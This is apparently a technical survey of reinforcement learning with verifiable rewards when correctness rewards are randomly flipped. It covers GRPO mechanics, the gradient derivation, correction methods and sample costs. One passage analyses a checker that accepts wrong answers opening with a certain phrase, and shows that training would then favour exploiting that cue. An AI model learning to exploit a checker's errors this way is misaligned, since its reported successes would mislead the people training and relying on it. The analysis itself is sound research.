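# Randomly flipped correctness rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code: how much training tolerates

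## Correctness rewards and what it means to flip them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small cases with known correct outputs. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 model's training recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with making the method popular.

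The method depends on the check being right, and real checks make mistakes. To find out how much error training can tolerate, several research groups have deliberately inverted a working check's verdicts at random, with a fixed probability p called the flip rate. Some correct answers then earn 0 and some wrong answers earn 1. Some models still learn at quite high flip rates, though the limit varies a lot between models and depends on how the experimenter applies the flips.

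### One training step

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. In each step, the model samples a group of responses to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and Zhang (2026) used 8 in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The check then gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.

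Suppose that 3 of 8 responses are correct. The average reward is 0.375, and subtracting it from each reward gives 0.625 for a correct response and −0.375 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of responses with positive differences and lowers the probability of those with negative differences. If all 8 responses earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step.

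GRPO adds one more operation. It divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the quantity known as the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of response i and r is the list of all rewards in the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantages come to about +1.29 and −0.77. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. Leaving out some refinements, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the resulting change to the model's parameters θ as

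Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where η is the learning rate, G is the group size and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives response yᵢ to prompt x. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make response i more likely. The sign of the advantage decides whether the update goes along that direction or against it, and its size decides how far.

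Dividing by the standard deviation, called standardisation, produces larger individual advantages on prompts where the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. When 4 of 8 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1, but when only 1 of 8 is correct, that response gets about 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes this bias. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. This matters for flipped rewards because a flip changes the standard deviation as well as the reward.

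GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which some flipping experiments still use. PPO also compares each response with a baseline, but it gets that baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the expected reward. As *DeepSeekMath* explains, the value network is typically about as large as the model in training, and it has to make a prediction at every token even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO replaces the value network with the group mean, so a flipped reward immediately shifts the baseline for every other response in its group. If the check wrongly rewards one of the five failures in the example above, the average reward rises to 0.5. Before standardisation, that response is then 0.5 above the average, and the three correct responses drop from 0.625 above it to 0.5.

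Ratio clipping and a KL penalty also keep the updates small. Ratio clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that sampled the response. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the direction the advantage pushes it, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, while Zhang switched it off. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage formula and the loss built around it are separate design choices. A flip changes the advantage, but its effect on the model also depends on the loss.

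After training, experimenters test the model on problems it has not trained on. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Larger values of k show whether the model can still find a right answer, even if only rarely. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in four has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of about 99% on that problem.

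### The flip

Random flipping inverts the check's verdict with probability p before it reaches the model, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Researchers call these flips symmetric because the same p applies to correct and incorrect answers.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 − p | p |
| Incorrect answer | p | 1 − p |

The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that earn nothing, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that earn a reward. Both equal p under symmetric flipping, but they can differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each direction its own probability, and in one experiment sets the false positive rate at 10% and the false negative rate at 20%.

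Youden's index, J, measures how well the reward still tracks correctness. It equals one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and −1 for a check that is always wrong. In the experiment just mentioned, J is 0.7. When flips are symmetric with probability p, J = 1 − 2p, and the size of the expected update scales with the same factor.

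The table shows why p = 0.5 is special. A correct answer earns 1 − p on average and an incorrect answer earns p. At p = 0.1 these averages are 0.9 and 0.1. At p = 0.5 both are 0.5, so the reward carries no information about whether the answer is correct, and more sampling won't change that. Above 0.5 the order reverses. At p = 0.7 a wrong answer earns 0.7 on average and a right one 0.3, so a model that learns well from its rewards will learn to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues call the three cases learning, neutral drift and anti-learning, according to whether J is above, at or below zero.

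Training code can flip one part of the reward and leave another unchanged. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) subtract 0.25 from the reward when a response contains no properly marked code block, and they don't change this penalty when they flip the test results. At p = 0.5 their model learns nothing about correctness from the tests, but it still gets accurate feedback on formatting.

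Even a modest flip rate can also send a large share of the rewards to wrong answers. If a hard prompt has a wrong-answer probability b of 0.9 and the flip rate is 10%, then on average, 10 of every 100 responses are correct and 9 of those are rewarded. The other 90 are wrong, and 9 of those are rewarded too, so half of the rewards go to wrong answers. The rewards still favor correct answers because each correct response is nine times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

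### Why experimenters break the reward on purpose

The usual checkers for mathematics and code err in opposite directions. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because the same quantity can be written in many ways. A checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers, for example. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets, with GPT-4o as the reference judge. Answers that the checkers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, a false negative rate of 14%, and only 78% on the hardest dataset.

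If J were all that mattered, a checker with a 14% false negative rate and almost no false positives would do about as much damage as symmetric flipping at 7%. This comparison is a useful but rough way to judge the injected rates, many of which are far higher. It is rough because Gupta and Joshi note that false positives do more damage than false negatives at equal J.

When code checkers make mistakes, they mostly accept incorrect programs, because a handful of tests can't cover every input. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that many of these experiments use, comes with about three tests per exercise. Zhang sampled programs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and selected those that passed these tests. Of these, 15.3% failed when re-run on an extended suite of about a hundred tests per exercise.

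The 15.3% figure is a share of the accepted programs, so it isn't the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If 60 of every 100 programs pass the short tests and 15.3% of those are wrong, the false positive rate is about 19%. If 90 of every 100 pass, it is about 58%. (Both calculations treat the longer suite as correct and assume that the short tests reject no correct program.) *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a mathematics checker had rejected and found 38.5% of them correct. That figure is likewise a share of the rejected answers, and the false negative rate also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

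A checker's error rate is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires a better checker, which makes errors too. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which training had rewarded a program that passed the short tests and failed the extended ones. Under the first set of written rules, 69% of them were real bugs. That share fell to 60% and then to 48% as a human adjudicator worked through the exceptions. The rest came largely from defective extended tests, invalid inputs and similar artefacts. Error rates also change during training. Huang and colleagues found that the mathematics checkers missed more correct answers as the models producing them got stronger, so a rate measured before a run may not hold at the end.

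Natural errors are therefore poorly suited to finding out how much error is too much. Suppose an experimenter trains one model with a good checker and another with a bad one, and the second model does worse. The checkers differ both in how often they err and in which answers they get wrong, so the experimenter can't tell which difference made the second model worse. Plesner and colleagues make this point about their own comparison of two model-based checkers. With injected flips, the experimenter sets the rate, which is the same for right and wrong answers, and can raise it from 5% to 50% while holding everything else fixed. The experimenter can then score the trained model with the unflipped check.

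Injected flips are less realistic than the errors of an actual grader. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, but injected flips are not consistent in this way unless the experimenter makes them so. Errors that depend on the response can affect training quite differently from random ones.

Even "clean" rewards, which have not been flipped, still contain the original checker's errors. If the flips are independent of those errors, the J values of the checker and the flips multiply, so a checker with a J of 0.86 and a 20% flip rate give a combined J of 0.86 × 0.6, or about 0.52. The coin-toss point stays at p = 0.5 whatever the checker's quality, because the flips' J is zero there.

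### Where loss begins and where learning stops

Tolerance to flipped rewards can be described by two thresholds, which lie far apart. The onset of loss is the lowest tested flip rate at which the trained model scores clearly below the clean baseline, meaning the same training run with unflipped rewards. The breakdown point is the lowest tested flip rate at which training no longer improves on the starting model. Between the two, the model still learns, but it ends up worse than it would have with clean rewards. The onset matters when deciding whether to pay for a better checker, and the breakdown point matters when no better checker is available and the choice is whether to train at all.

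The theory applies more directly to the second. Since J reaches zero at p = 0.5, learning about correctness should stop there, and a run that fails at 30% needs further explanation. The flip table doesn't determine where the onset should fall, which depends on how long the experimenter trains and how finely they can measure.

The flip rate at which training starts to suffer is hard to measure precisely. In the main experiment of Plesner and colleagues, clean training raised the score of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.487 to about 0.89 on Python exercises. When flips inverted all the rewards of a group together, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean baseline at every tested rate up to 20%, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at a 20% flip rate runs from 2.9 points below the baseline to 1.8 above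 it, so a small loss could have begun well below 40%, where a strict reader would put the onset. The choice of score also affects whether a loss is visible. At 40% flips, pass@1 fell to 0.756, from 0.814 in the clean runs, while pass@16 matched the baseline.

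## Why random flipping shrinks the expected gradient without turning it

When rewards are flipped at random with the same probability p for correct and incorrect answers, the average update points in the same direction as the clean update and is 1 − 2p times as long. A 20% flip rate leaves 60% of the length, and a 40% rate leaves 20%. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but several of those lines rely on assumptions that ordinary training code violates.

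### The derivation

Let r be the clean reward of a response, either 1 or 0, and let r′ be the reward that reaches the model. With probability 1 − p there is no flip and r′ = r. With probability p there is one and r′ = 1 − r. The average over the two cases, for a response with clean reward r, is

E[r′ | r] = (1 − p)·r + p·(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)·r

So flipping adds a constant p to the average reward of every response and narrows the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer from 1 to 1 − 2p.

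To see what this does to training, write s for ∇ log π(y | x), the gradient term in the update rule, which statisticians call the score function. The model's accuracy on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x)·r(y) over all possible responses y. Since ∇π equals π·∇ log π, the gradient of that accuracy is

∇ accuracy = Σ r(y)·∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x)·r(y)·s(y) = E[r·s]

This is the clean policy gradient, the direction in which accuracy on the prompt rises fastest. Training estimates it by multiplying reward and score for each sampled response and averaging. With flipped rewards the same average becomes

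E[r′·s] = E[(p + (1 − 2p)·r)·s] = p·E[s] + (1 − 2p)·E[r·s]

The term p·E[s] is zero. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and that gradient is E[s]. (Put less formally, a bonus that every response receives gives the model no reason to prefer one response to another.) What remains is

E[r′·s] = (1 − 2p)·∇ accuracy

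GRPO also gets rid of the constant in a more direct way, by subtracting the group mean. The expected flipped rewards of a group have the mean p + (1 − 2p)·mean(r), so the p cancels in the subtraction:

E[r′ᵢ − mean(r′)] = (1 − 2p)·(rᵢ − mean(r))

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant within every group. The score function averages to zero only over many samples, so without a baseline some of the constant would remain as noise in a single batch. The group-mean argument also relies only on the fact that averages add, so it holds even when the flips within a group are correlated, as when one random draw inverts the whole group.

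The group mean includes the response's own reward, which also shrinks the expected update slightly. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected centred update is 1 − 1/G times the policy gradient for a group of G responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight. This factor applies to both clean and flipped training, so the ratio between them is still 1 − 2p. The ratio is the same in PPO. A value network that has learned to predict the flipped rewards predicts p plus (1 − 2p) times the clean value, and subtracting that prediction from the flipped reward leaves, in expectation, 1 − 2p times the clean advantage.

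None of this requires equal error rates. In general, the average reward is

E[r′ | r] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r = FPR + J·r

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate takes the place of the constant p and drops out in the same way, and J takes the place of 1 − 2p. The error rates therefore affect the expected mean-centred gradient only through J, whichever way the checker errs.

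### Eight responses, three of them correct

The earlier group of eight responses had three correct ones. If each reward is flipped with probability 0.2, a correct response receives 0.8 on average and an incorrect one receives 0.2. The expected group mean is then (3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.425.

| | Clean reward | Clean, minus the mean of 0.375 | Expected flipped reward | Expected flipped, minus the mean of 0.425 |
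|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (3) | 1 | +0.625 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| Incorrect (5) | 0 | −0.375 | 0.2 | −0.225 |

Both entries in the last column are 0.6 times their clean values. On average, training therefore still makes correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely, but with updates 60% as large.

These are averages over all possible flips, and a single training step can look quite different. At p = 0.2, the chance that a group of eight contains no flips is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Suppose three of the eight responses are correct, but one correct answer loses its reward and one incorrect answer gains one. Three responses still earn a reward, so the incorrect answer gets an advantage of +0.625 and the correct one gets −0.375. On those two responses, the update goes the wrong way at full strength. The derivation shows only that good steps outweigh such steps on average. The number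 of samples needed for that average to become visible depends on the variance, which depends on more than the factor 1 − 2p.

The identity also compares two updates of the same model. After one flipped update, the clean and flipped runs have different parameters and sample different responses. Each later expected update in the flipped run is a shrunken version of the clean gradient at that run's own parameters, which differs from the gradient the clean run follows.

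### What the algebra needs from the flips

Replacing r′ with its average is legitimate only if the chance of a flip depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose instead that a checker rejects 20% of correct answers at random and accepts incorrect answers only if they open with a certain phrase, as 20% of the model's incorrect answers happen to do. Both error rates are 20% and J is 0.6, as with random flips. But an incorrect answer with the phrase always receives a reward of 1, while a correct answer receives 0.8 on average. The highest expected reward therefore comes from giving an incorrect answer that opens with the phrase, and the false positive rate rises as more incorrect answers open that way.

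Cai and colleagues express this failure as a covariance. Among equally correct responses, the expected update gains an extra term whenever the checker's errors correlate with the score function, meaning with features of a response that training can make more common. Injecting flips at random makes this covariance zero by construction, but with a real checker, zero covariance is an assumption. Where superficial cues predict the checker's verdicts, they recommend a more robust checker or a model of its errors that varies with the response.

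Flip rates that differ between prompts do less harm. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) lets both error rates depend on the prompt. Each prompt's gradient then shrinks by its own factor but keeps its direction. The batch's total gradient can still change direction, because prompts with reliable checks count for more than prompts with unreliable ones. Persistent flips are an extreme case. If a single random draw inverts a prompt's rewards for the whole run, that prompt's gradient is fully reversed every time the prompt comes up, and the factor 1 − 2p describes only the average over many prompts.

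The flips must also cover the entire reward. The constant p cancels because every response in the group receives it, but in the code experiments of Plesner and colleagues the formatting penalty is never flipped, so some responses don't receive p. Without flips, a failing program inside a code block gets a reward of 0, and a response with no code block gets −0.25. At p = 0.2 the failing program gets 0.2 on average and the other response still gets −0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Meanwhile, the gap between passing and failing programs shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The expected update in such a group therefore turns towards formatting and is no longer the clean gradient times a constant. This change may even help early in training, when many responses run out of tokens before they reach an answer.

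### What the rest of the algorithm does to the factor

The derivation so far covers mean-centred rewards and a plain gradient step. GRPO usually also divides the centred rewards by their group's standard deviation, clips the policy ratio, and uses an adaptive optimiser. It sometimes adds a KL penalty.

Standardisation is nonlinear, so it changes the factor 1 − 2p. For large groups, El Mansouri and colleagues show that the signal is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, compared with 1 divided by the standard deviation of the clean rewards in clean training. Symmetric flips move the share of rewarded responses towards one half, where the standard deviation is largest, so the division shrinks the signal further. At p = 0.2, the total factor is 0.6 on a prompt with a wrong-answer probability b of 0.5, but 0.41 at b = 0.9 and 0.15 at b = 0.99. Small groups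 differ slightly. Averaging over every possible pattern of independent flips in a group of eight gives 0.61 with three correct responses and 0.48 with one. On any single prompt the direction stays the same, because all correct responses still share one positive expected advantage and all incorrect ones share one negative one. The balance between prompts changes, however, because very hard and very easy prompts lose much of the extra weight that standardisation normally gives them. When the error rates are unequal, the kind of error also matters. At b = 0.9, a false positive rate of 30% leaves 0.43 of the clean signal and a false negative rate of 30% leaves 0.82, although J is 0.7 in both cases. This could partly explain why false positives do more damage at equal J, as Gupta and Joshi report, though the asymmetry is reversed on very easy prompts.

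Clipping contributes a term of its own. Let ρ be a token's probability ratio, updated model over sampling model, and let L and U be the limits at which clipping starts, 0.8 and 1.28 in the runs of Plesner and colleagues. The clipped objective for one token with advantage A is

ℓ(ρ, A) = min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, L, U)·A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. Inside the limits, ℓ is simply ρ·A, and reversing the sign of the advantage reverses the sign of ℓ. Outside them the symmetry fails. At ρ = 1.5, an advantage of +1 gives 1.28 and an advantage of −1 gives −1.5, so the two don't cancel but add up to −0.22. Plesner and colleagues work out the consequence for flips that invert a whole group at once, which turn A into −A with probability p even after standardisation:

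E[ℓ(ρ, A′)] = (1 − 2p)·ℓ(ρ, A) − p·|A|·D(ρ)

Here A′ is the advantage after the possible flip, and D(ρ) is how far the ratio lies outside the limits, or zero if it lies inside them.

In the example, clipping flattens the objective at ρ = 1.5, so clean training has no gradient there. With flips, the extra term has a slope of −p and pulls the ratio back towards the limits. The pull depends only on the size of the advantage, not on whether the answer was correct, so it restrains tokens whose probability has already moved a long way. At p = 0.5 it is the only term left. The formula doesn't apply unchanged to flips of single responses, because such a flip changes the other advantages in the group rather than reversing them all.

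The effect of clipping depends on how many updates training makes per round of sampling. At the first update, every probability ratio equals 1 and the clipping term is zero. Plesner and colleagues sampled 48 prompts with 16 responses each and list a batch size of 96, which suggests eight updates per round, so clipping could affect the later ones. Cai and colleagues expect clipping to be rare when updates are small.

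Random flips shrink the reward gradient but not the gradient of a KL penalty, so the sum of the two turns towards the reference model. Ignoring standardisation, flipping 20% of rewards gives the expected update the same direction as clean rewards with a penalty weight 1/0.6 times as large. The weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would act like 0.067.

In an idealised version of GRPO with this penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that accuracy settles at a strictly lower level under flipped rewards than under clean ones, however long training runs. They conclude that the weakened signal prevents the model from ever recovering the clean optimum. That sounds like a serious objection to the view that random flips only slow training down, but their own formula shows that the loss can be tiny. In it, training raises the log-odds of a correct answer above the starting model's by

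(1 − 2p) / (β·σ′)

where β is the penalty weight and σ′ is the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, which can't exceed 0.5. With β = 0.04 and p = 0.2 this comes to at least 30. A rise of 30 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about ten trillion, which takes any realistic starting accuracy to practically 100%. Clean rewards would do the same. The proven loss becomes noticeable only under a much stronger penalty, or at flip rates close to one half. If the penalty is switched off, as Plesner and colleagues had it, the argument doesn't apply at all, since a positive multiple of a gradient is zero exactly where the gradient is zero. Real runs fall well short of 100% for reasons outside this model, such as a limited number of training steps and problems that the model can't solve.

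How much flipping shrinks the training steps also depends on the optimiser. Most of these experiments use Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running root-mean-square of its recent gradients. Flipping shrinks the average gradient much more than the individual ones, many of which are about as large as before but point the wrong way. When sampling noise dominates the gradients, the root-mean-square hardly changes, and the average step falls nearly in proportion to 1 − 2p. When batches are large enough to average most of the noise away, both quantities shrink together, so the division cancels most of the change and the step stays almost the same size. A factor of 0.6 on the gradient could therefore mean anything from a 40% smaller average step to almost no difference, and Plesner and colleagues warn against inferring the change in step size from the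 change in the gradient.

### The same factor in older work

The algebra is some years older than RLVR. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied agents that play games and solve control tasks with randomly corrupted rewards. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each observed reward for each true reward. When there are only two possible rewards, the matrix is the flip table from the previous section, and its determinant is J, or 1 − 2p under symmetric flipping.

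They use the matrix to undo the errors, an idea that they take from work on mislabelled data in supervised learning by Natarajan and colleagues. If the flip rate is known, the agent can replace each observed reward with a surrogate:

r̂ = (r′ − p) / (1 − 2p)

At p = 0.2, the surrogate reward replaces an observed 1 with about 1.33 and an observed 0 with about −0.33. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The surrogate therefore equals the true reward on average, although its individual values are never exactly 0 or 1. As p approaches 0.5, both values grow without limit in magnitude, and at 0.5 the matrix of flip probabilities has no inverse.

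Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it learns from these surrogates. They also explain why this doesn't contradict an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, that corrupted rewards can mislead any agent if nothing is known about how the corruption works. The guarantee depends on the assumption that errors are random and follow a fixed matrix, which the phrase-accepting checker above doesn't satisfy.

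In their experiments, the surrogate raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. These gains may not carry over to language models. A game gives a reward at every step and can end early or late, so a constant added to each reward may favour longer or shorter games, and removing it can change which behaviour is best. In RLVR each response usually gets a single reward, so the constant drops out of the expected gradient even without a correction.

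### What a correction can add

Cai and colleagues applied this surrogate to GRPO as "backward correction", in the form (r′ − FPR) / J, which covers unequal error rates. But the formula shifts every reward by the same amount and multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and standardisation undoes both steps. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier.

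For example, consider a group of eight responses, four of which have an observed reward of 1 and four a reward of 0. Without the correction, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With it, the rewards become 1.33 and −0.33, the mean stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.83, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The correction therefore has no effect on training, apart from that of the tiny constant in the denominator. Cai and colleagues point this out, and their implementation instead divides by a fixed or slowly changing scale and compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

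Without standardisation, the backward correction multiplies the mean-centred rewards by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.67 at p = 0.2. This restores the expected gradient to the length it would have without flips, but it magnifies the errors by the same factor. For plain gradient steps without a KL penalty, raising the learning rate by two thirds at p = 0.2 would have the same effect. Under Adam, a constant multiplier mostly cancels.

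Their other method, the forward correction, leaves the reward alone and gives each response a weight in the update: FNR if the observed reward is 1, and FNR − 1 if it is 0. Both cases fit a single expression,

w = r′ − (1 − FNR)

which is the observed reward minus a fixed baseline. Under symmetric flipping at p = 0.2 the baseline is 0.8, so a rewarded response gets +0.2 and an unrewarded one gets −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and an incorrect one has 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.6. On average, the method leaves correct answers alone and pushes incorrect ones down.

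The expected gradient under this correction is J times the clean one, the same as the uncorrected rewards give before centring, so the correction does not remove the noise. Because the score function averages to zero, any fixed baseline gives the same expected gradient, and a wrong estimate of the false negative rate does not change its direction. Even with a perfect checker, the method would differ from GRPO, because it would give correct responses a weight of 0 and failed ones a weight of −1, so training would only push down the probability of failed responses.

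In practice, the forward correction differs from GRPO because of its baseline. A group in which every response fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update, whereas the forward correction at p = 0.2 gives all eight responses a weight of −0.8. The correction also interacts differently with clipping, because clipping treats positive and negative weights differently. Subtracting the group mean would reduce the method to an ordinary update on noisy rewards, so Cai and colleagues leave that step out. They report higher scores with both corrections than without, but the corrected runs also differ from ordinary GRPO in their baseline and scaling. Testing the correction itself would require an uncorrected run with the same baseline and scaling.

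Under symmetric flips with a single known rate, the expected gradient already points in the right direction, so only its length needs correcting. Restoring the length matters when another part of the update, such as a KL penalty, has a fixed strength. If flip rates differ between prompts and the experimenter knows each one, a correction can also restore the balance between prompts. No correction based only on the observed reward and the flip rate can identify which rewards were flipped, because a wrong answer with a flipped reward and a right answer with an unflipped one both receive a 1. Distinguishing them requires more evidence about the responses, from a second check or more samples.

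## What the smaller gradient costs in samples and training time

Flipping rewards at random with probability p shrinks the average update but leaves individual updates about as large as before, which lowers the signal relative to the noise. The smaller average update alone slows training by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p). Where noise also limits training, the number of samples needed grows with the square of that factor.

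### How many responses it takes to find the direction

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model gives each half the time. The expected reward is 0.5 at every flip rate, so mean-centring turns a reward of 1 into +0.5 and a reward of 0 into −0.5. If training adjusts only the log-odds of the right answer, the score function is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one.

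Multiplying the two gives each response's contribution to the gradient. A right answer with its proper reward contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25, and a wrong answer with its proper reward contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 as well. A flip turns either contribution into −0.25. The average contribution is therefore

(1 − p)·0.25 − p·0.25 = (1 − 2p)/4

The square of a contribution is always 1/16, with or without a flip, so the variance is

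1/16 − (1 − 2p)²/16 = [1 − (1 − 2p)²]/16

As p goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the mean falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to about 0.245.

Averaging n independent responses divides the standard deviation by √n. A common rule of thumb treats a mean as clearly different from zero once it reaches two standard errors, which here requires

(1 − 2p)/4 = 2·√(1 − (1 − 2p)²) / (4√n)

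and therefore

n = 4[1 − (1 − 2p)²] / (1 − 2p)²

At p = 0.4 this comes to 96 responses, and their average still has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. With 16 responses, the average has the wrong sign 14% of the time and is exactly zero another 14% of the time.

The formula gives n = 0 for clean rewards, because at 50% accuracy every unflipped contribution is the same. That is a quirk of the midpoint. For any wrong-answer probability b, the same calculation gives

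n = 4[p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²(1 − 2b)²] / [(1 − 2p)²·b(1 − b)]

| Flip rate | Slowdown 1/(1 − 2p) | Responses needed at b = 0.5 | Responses needed at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 | 87 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 96 | 295 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 396 | 1,128 |

A hard prompt needs 28 responses even with clean rewards, because right answers are rare and sampling is noisy. Flipping 10% of the rewards raises that number by only about a fifth, but flipping 30% triples it and flipping 40% multiplies it by ten.

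The slowdown and the sample counts answer different questions. Suppose training has to move the log-odds by a distance D, and treat the average gradient as constant along the way. With learning rate η, this takes 4D/[η(1 − 2p)] responses, which is the simple slowdown. Meanwhile the random parts of the updates pile up a variance of

ηD·[1 − (1 − 2p)²] / [4(1 − 2p)]

If the learning rate is small enough, this variance is negligible and training needs only 1/(1 − 2p) times as many responses as it would without flips. Otherwise, the experimenter has to lower the learning rate or use larger batches. At high flip rates, keeping the variance constant requires lowering the learning rate roughly in proportion to 1 − 2p, and the number of responses then grows as 1/(1 − 2p)².

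Real training falls somewhere between the two. A single group of 16 responses is far too small to determine a prompt's update direction reliably at p = 0.4, but each round in Plesner and colleagues' experiments pools 768 responses, and later rounds return to the same prompts. Pooling helps to the extent that different prompts push the parameters in similar directions. The calculation also assumes that each response's reward is flipped independently. If one random draw inverts the rewards for a whole group, the responses in it are no longer independent evidence.

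The backward correction of Cai and colleagues doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because it magnifies the noise along with the signal. At p = 0.4 and b = 0.5, that number is still 96.

### The same inverse square in supervised learning

The inverse square has been known since the 1980s from a simpler problem. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) considered a learner that uses labelled examples to choose one of N candidate rules. Each label is inverted independently with probability p. With clean labels and (1/ε)·ln(N/δ) examples, the learner can choose any rule that agrees with every example, and with probability at least 1 − δ that rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

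With flipped labels, even the true rule disagrees with some examples, so the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. A rule that errs on a share d of cases disagrees with the observed labels at the rate

d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p)

The true rule disagrees at the rate p. A rule with an error above ε is therefore separated from the true one by at least ε(1 − 2p), and flipping has narrowed the gap by the same factor that shrinks the policy gradient. Telling apart two rates that differ by a gap Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. Carried through, the argument shows that

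m = 2·ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2p)²]

examples are enough. If the learner doesn't know p, an upper bound below one half can take its place.

Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who wants to be 98% sure of having a rule that spots smugglers with at least 80% accuracy. If the official is choosing among 1,000 rules, the bound for clean labels is 55 travellers, while the bound for noisy labels is about 900 at p = 0.1 and 14,400 at p = 0.4. Part of the increase from 55 to 900 comes from the squared ε in the noisy bound and has little to do with the flips. A later paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, gives a bound that grows only as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, but still grows as the inverse square of the distance between p and one half.

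The bound doesn't transfer directly to RLVR. It covers the number of examples but not computation, and Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. Their learner also works from a fixed set of examples, whereas a language model in training generates its own, which change as the model improves. The number of samples needed to tell two nearby averages apart still applies.

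### A formula for the whole learning curve

To see what flips do over a full run, Rad and colleagues drop the sampling noise and follow the average update, an approach that physicists call a mean-field model. For a single prompt, the wrong-answer probability b (their paper calls it p) changes according to

db/dt = −η·(J/σ)·[b(1 − b)]²

where t counts training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Under symmetric flipping, J is 1 − 2p and σ² is p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²·b(1 − b).

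The ratio J/σ is the gap between the average advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one, after standardisation. The factor b(1 − b) is squared because it enters twice. The model produces wrong answers with probability b and right ones with probability 1 − b, so averaging the score function over both multiplies the gap by b(1 − b) and gives a change in log-odds. Converting that into a change in probability multiplies it by b(1 − b) again, since a given shift in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near one half.

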